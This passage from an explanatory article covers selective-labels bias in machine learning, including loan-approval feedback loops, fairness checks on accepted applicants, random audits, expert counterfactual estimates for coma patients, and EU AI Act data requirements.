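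*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to the worst allowed model, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. In the paper's example, a bank uses a logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, and every applicant would repay. The model has no intercept and a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. Its slope can be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the bank saw all the outcomes, the best slope would be zero. But at any positive slope, the bank accepts only the 10% with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining raises the slope to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model gives each of the other applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying.

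This model is unusually crude. Even with complete data, it assigns each person a 50% chance of repaying, although everyone would repay. The example proves that retraining on accepted cases has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the error is likely to be in practice.

Their remedy uses the rejected applicants' features. For each rejected applicant, the developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment and trains against a pessimistic loss based on these limits. Suppose that retraining with all outcomes would cut the distance to the stable model to at most a fraction η of its previous value, and that missing outcomes add an error of at most κ each time. In the long run, the distance is then at most

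κ + ηκ + η²κ + … = κ / (1 − η).

That is 2κ if η is 0.5 and 10κ if η is 0.9. For logistic regression, the bound on κ gets smaller as the bank rejects fewer people or narrows the limits for those it rejects.

The limits on rejected applicants' repayment rates can come from similar applicants whom the bank accepted. Suppose the repayment rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score. If people at the cutoff repay 50% of the time, people two units below it must repay between 20% and 80% of the time. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, the average lower and upper limits for rejected applicants narrowed to about 16% and 24%. The method came closer to the stable model than the other methods that didn't have access to the missing outcomes. Adding data from earlier versions of the model to ordinary retraining made almost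 no difference.

The method relies mainly on the maximum rate of change, which is 15 points in this example. In the main experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the correct value. Values 50% too high or too low did little harm to the results, but that was in a simulation where the repayment rate changed smoothly. They acknowledge that the value can't be estimated from accepted cases alone when the bank uses a fixed cutoff. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

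### Checking fairness on accepted applicants

Feedback can also hide unequal treatment between groups. One common fairness standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in every group. The loan officers accepted 90% of future repayers among the original applicants and 30% among the freelancers, a gap of 60 points. A bank that looks only at its borrowers will find no gap, because everyone in that data who repaid had been accepted. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that this gap is always zero among accepted people, and that two other common fairness measures can also be zero there when the true gap is not.

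Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can reverse which group appears more likely to repay. The true repayment rates are 70% for the original applicants and 90% for the freelancers. If the bank assumes that the people its officers rejected would behave like those they accepted, it estimates rates of 87.5% and 75%. Each group's error is the share of applicants rejected times the average prediction error for those applicants. For the original applicants, this is 28% × 62.5 points, so the estimate is 17.5 points too high. For the freelancers, it is 64% × 23.4 points, so the estimate is 15 points too low.

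The paper's method trains a decision policy and a model for the missing outcomes together. It weights past cases by the chance that at least one of the policies used so far would have accepted someone with the same features. It also discourages policies that lead to very large weights, so in practice it accepts some applicants who look risky.

In a simulated lending market, the method reduced the gap in equality of opportunity to 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for methods that used only accepted people's outcomes. But it earned less, scoring 1,246 on the paper's measure of reward from a starting stock of 1,000, while the others scored about 1,625. In a simulation of school admissions, no method reached the target gap of 0.05, including one that had access to every outcome.

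These results depend on everyone having had some chance of acceptance, and on decisions being independent of the outcome among people with the same recorded features. Both assumptions are reasonable for a policy that a computer applies from the start, but not for old records of loan officers' decisions.

### A gate that chooses its own training data

The same loop can arise inside an AI system. Running a large model is expensive, so developers may use a small model as a gate to decide which jobs are worth running. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) examine this design in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* The gate learns only from the results of the jobs it lets through. If it wrongly scores a job low, the job doesn't run and the score may never be corrected.

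Such a gate can be used to pick practice problems for a language model. In a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times and learns from it only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing a mixed result. If the model improves until it solves the problem 30% of the time, the chance rises to 94%. A gate that rejected the problem earlier gets no direct evidence of this change, although results on similar problems that it let through may indicate it.

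If the gate computes its estimate from recorded features, the unseen results are missing at random in Rubin's sense, because selection depends only on those features. Wang and colleagues describe them as missing not at random, because the gate's own estimate determines which ones are missing. The problem is a lack of overlap, since jobs below the gate's threshold have no chance of running. Fixing this requires running some of those jobs at a known rate, and making the gate choose more randomly among jobs above the threshold doesn't help.

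They report no experiment testing this remedy. It is an open question how high the rate must be while both models and the supply of jobs keep changing, and they consider this the part of their framework that most needs theory. An earlier section described the related problem of training on a model's selected outputs.

### What improves when the model is the filter

When a model replaces the officers, selection depends only on the recorded file, so the default rate among accepted applicants with a given file is correct for everyone with that file. But the switch can make the gaps in the data worse. The officers accepted at least some freelancers, while a fixed cutoff accepts either everyone with a given file or no one, and rejected applicants produce no repayment data.

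The bank also knows the acceptance probabilities because it set them. If it accepts a random 5% of the applicants below the cutoff, it can count each one it accepts as 20 applicants in later training and testing. This is inverse-probability weighting with known weights, and it works as long as no probability is zero. The probabilities can differ between applicants, so the bank could accept more people just below the cutoff, where a wrong decision costs less.

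The bank loses this advantage if staff can overrule the model or if applicants turn down its offers, because private information then affects which outcomes the bank sees again. Data from loans that officers made before the change are still biased, so the bank should keep them separate from data on the new loans.

### What a random audit costs

Suppose the bank still has its officers and wants to know the true default rate of the original applicants. It lends to 100 of the 280 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and about 75 of them default. The estimated overall rate is

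9% + 0.28 × 75% = 30%.

The 9% comes from the 90 known defaults among 1,000 applicants. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.28 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 2.4 percentage points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty because it ignores that the sample includes more than a third of the rejected applicants. Without the audit, the worst-case bounds were 28 percentage points apart.

If a repaid loan earns the bank €250 and a default costs it €1,000, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 20%.

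| Rejected applicants accepted | Expected defaults | Expected loss | Margin of error on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | €17,000 | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 38 | €34,000 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 75 | €69,000 | 2.4 points |

Halving the audit's margin of error quadruples its cost, but even the smallest audit would probably stop the bank from trusting the prediction of 12.5% and lending to all 1,000 applicants. Lending to everyone would lose the bank €125,000, whereas its officers' selection earns €67,500.

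An audit can also make money. If the bank lends to 100 of the freelancers that the 15% rule rejects, it can expect 10 defaults and a profit of €12,500. The estimated default rate would be about 10%, give or take 6 points, clearly below the predicted 25%. Lending to all 1,000 freelancers would then earn €125,000. An audit is therefore expensive mainly where the bank was right to reject people. The bank must choose the audited applicants at random and not let staff remove the ones who worry them.

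### Where random trials are not acceptable

The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. In the audit of 100 rejected applicants, about 75 would have a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record. The law may also forbid such loans. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender could probably justify a loan to a freelancer with a 25% predicted chance of default, but would struggle to justify one to someone it expects to default.

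In other fields, the risk falls on people who have no say in the experiment. A court can't release a random tenth of the defendants it considers dangerous, because they could hurt other people. But a police department could send some of its patrols to randomly chosen districts without much harm.

Earlier sections described substitutes that use existing differences between lenient and strict decision-makers, or later illness among untested patients. Sometimes a milder trial is possible, such as a very small loan or a harmless test. When none of these is available, experts can estimate what would have happened.

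Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) study such estimates for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Doctors often withdraw life support when they expect no recovery, and the patient's death then makes the forecast appear correct. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors will withdraw life support.

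Of the 2,497 patients, 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 68% of these recovered. The other 1,429 had life support withdrawn or suffered another fatal event, such as organ failure, so it is unknown whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The researchers trained some models on the known outcomes alone and others on the known outcomes and the experts' estimates together.

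| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average difference from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC for known outcomes barely changes, although the models predict very different chances of recovery for patients with unknown outcomes. The Brier score gets much worse as the expert estimates gain influence. Predicting 68% for everyone would score 0.22 on the known outcomes, which is better than either model that used the expert estimates.

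Part of this deterioration is expected. If patients with unknown outcomes had worse prospects than patients with known outcomes and the same recorded features, the correct prediction for a new patient would lie between the two groups' recovery rates, and would look too low when tested only on known outcomes. But the two models that used expert estimates also gave 8 and 32 times the usual weight to patients known not to have recovered, which lowers their predictions regardless of the experts' estimates. The study therefore can't show which of the three models would be most accurate for new patients.

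The experts may also be wrong in the same direction as the doctors. If hospitals usually withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, few experts have seen such a patient recover. A model that learns to match the experts' judgement is useful only if that judgement is good. Shen and colleagues say that the estimates are not true outcomes and take a lot of clinical effort to collect. This study needed more than 4,000 estimates.

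### What to do before release

Many remedies in earlier sections need information that an organisation can easily save at the time but can rarely reconstruct later. For each case, it should record whether a person or a rule removed it, which version of the rule applied, and the probability of acceptance if chance played a part. It should keep the features of excluded cases where privacy law allows, and at least a count of them where it doesn't. The bank that kept its rejected files knows that the default rate is at most 37%, but the one that shredded them can't rule out a rate of 99%.

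The developer should then report the range that the data support, which is 9% to 37% for the original applicants, along with the single figure of 12.5% and the assumption behind it. When a kind of case has no recorded outcomes, such as applicants under 21 at a bank that never lends to them, the system should give no score and pass the case to a person. That person's decisions will also filter which outcomes are seen, so they need to be recorded too.

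A test on held-out cases should also be adjusted to match the population in which the model will be used. If a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, its overall error rate depends on the mix of ages.

| Group of patients | Share who are younger | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients at the first hospital | 80% | 14% |
| All patients at the first hospital | 60% | 18% |
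| All patients at the second hospital | 40% | 22% |

The held-out test gives 14%, and correcting only for who was tested gives 18%, but the second hospital should expect 22%. Ulichney and Coston's method makes both corrections when there are many features. It uses the labelled cases to predict the model's error for each kind of patient, then averages these predictions over the second hospital's patients. It then adjusts the average using weighted errors from the labelled cases, which makes the estimate less sensitive to moderate mistakes in the predictions.

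They tested their method on American intensive-care records, using a model trained at one hospital and three other hospitals as targets. When they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three targets. Real laboratory results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. With those results, correcting for selection alone gave much lower error estimates for some outcomes than their method did, but the true error is unknown. In further simulations, every method they compared became biased when something unrecorded influenced both who was tested and the outcome. Doctors who order tests after seeing the patient may be responding to such unrecorded information, so their hospital would still need a range of possible errors rather than a single estimate.

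### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must consider where the data came from, what they assume the data represent, and whether there are gaps. They must also check for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible.

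These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

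The Act doesn't prescribe a test of whether data are representative, and it doesn't require random audits. A developer might compare the features of the people in the training data with those of the people the system will assess. The loan data would pass this check, because the 720 borrowers' files have exactly the same features as the 1,000 applicants' files. The default rate would still be 12.5% for the borrowers, compared with 30% for the applicants.
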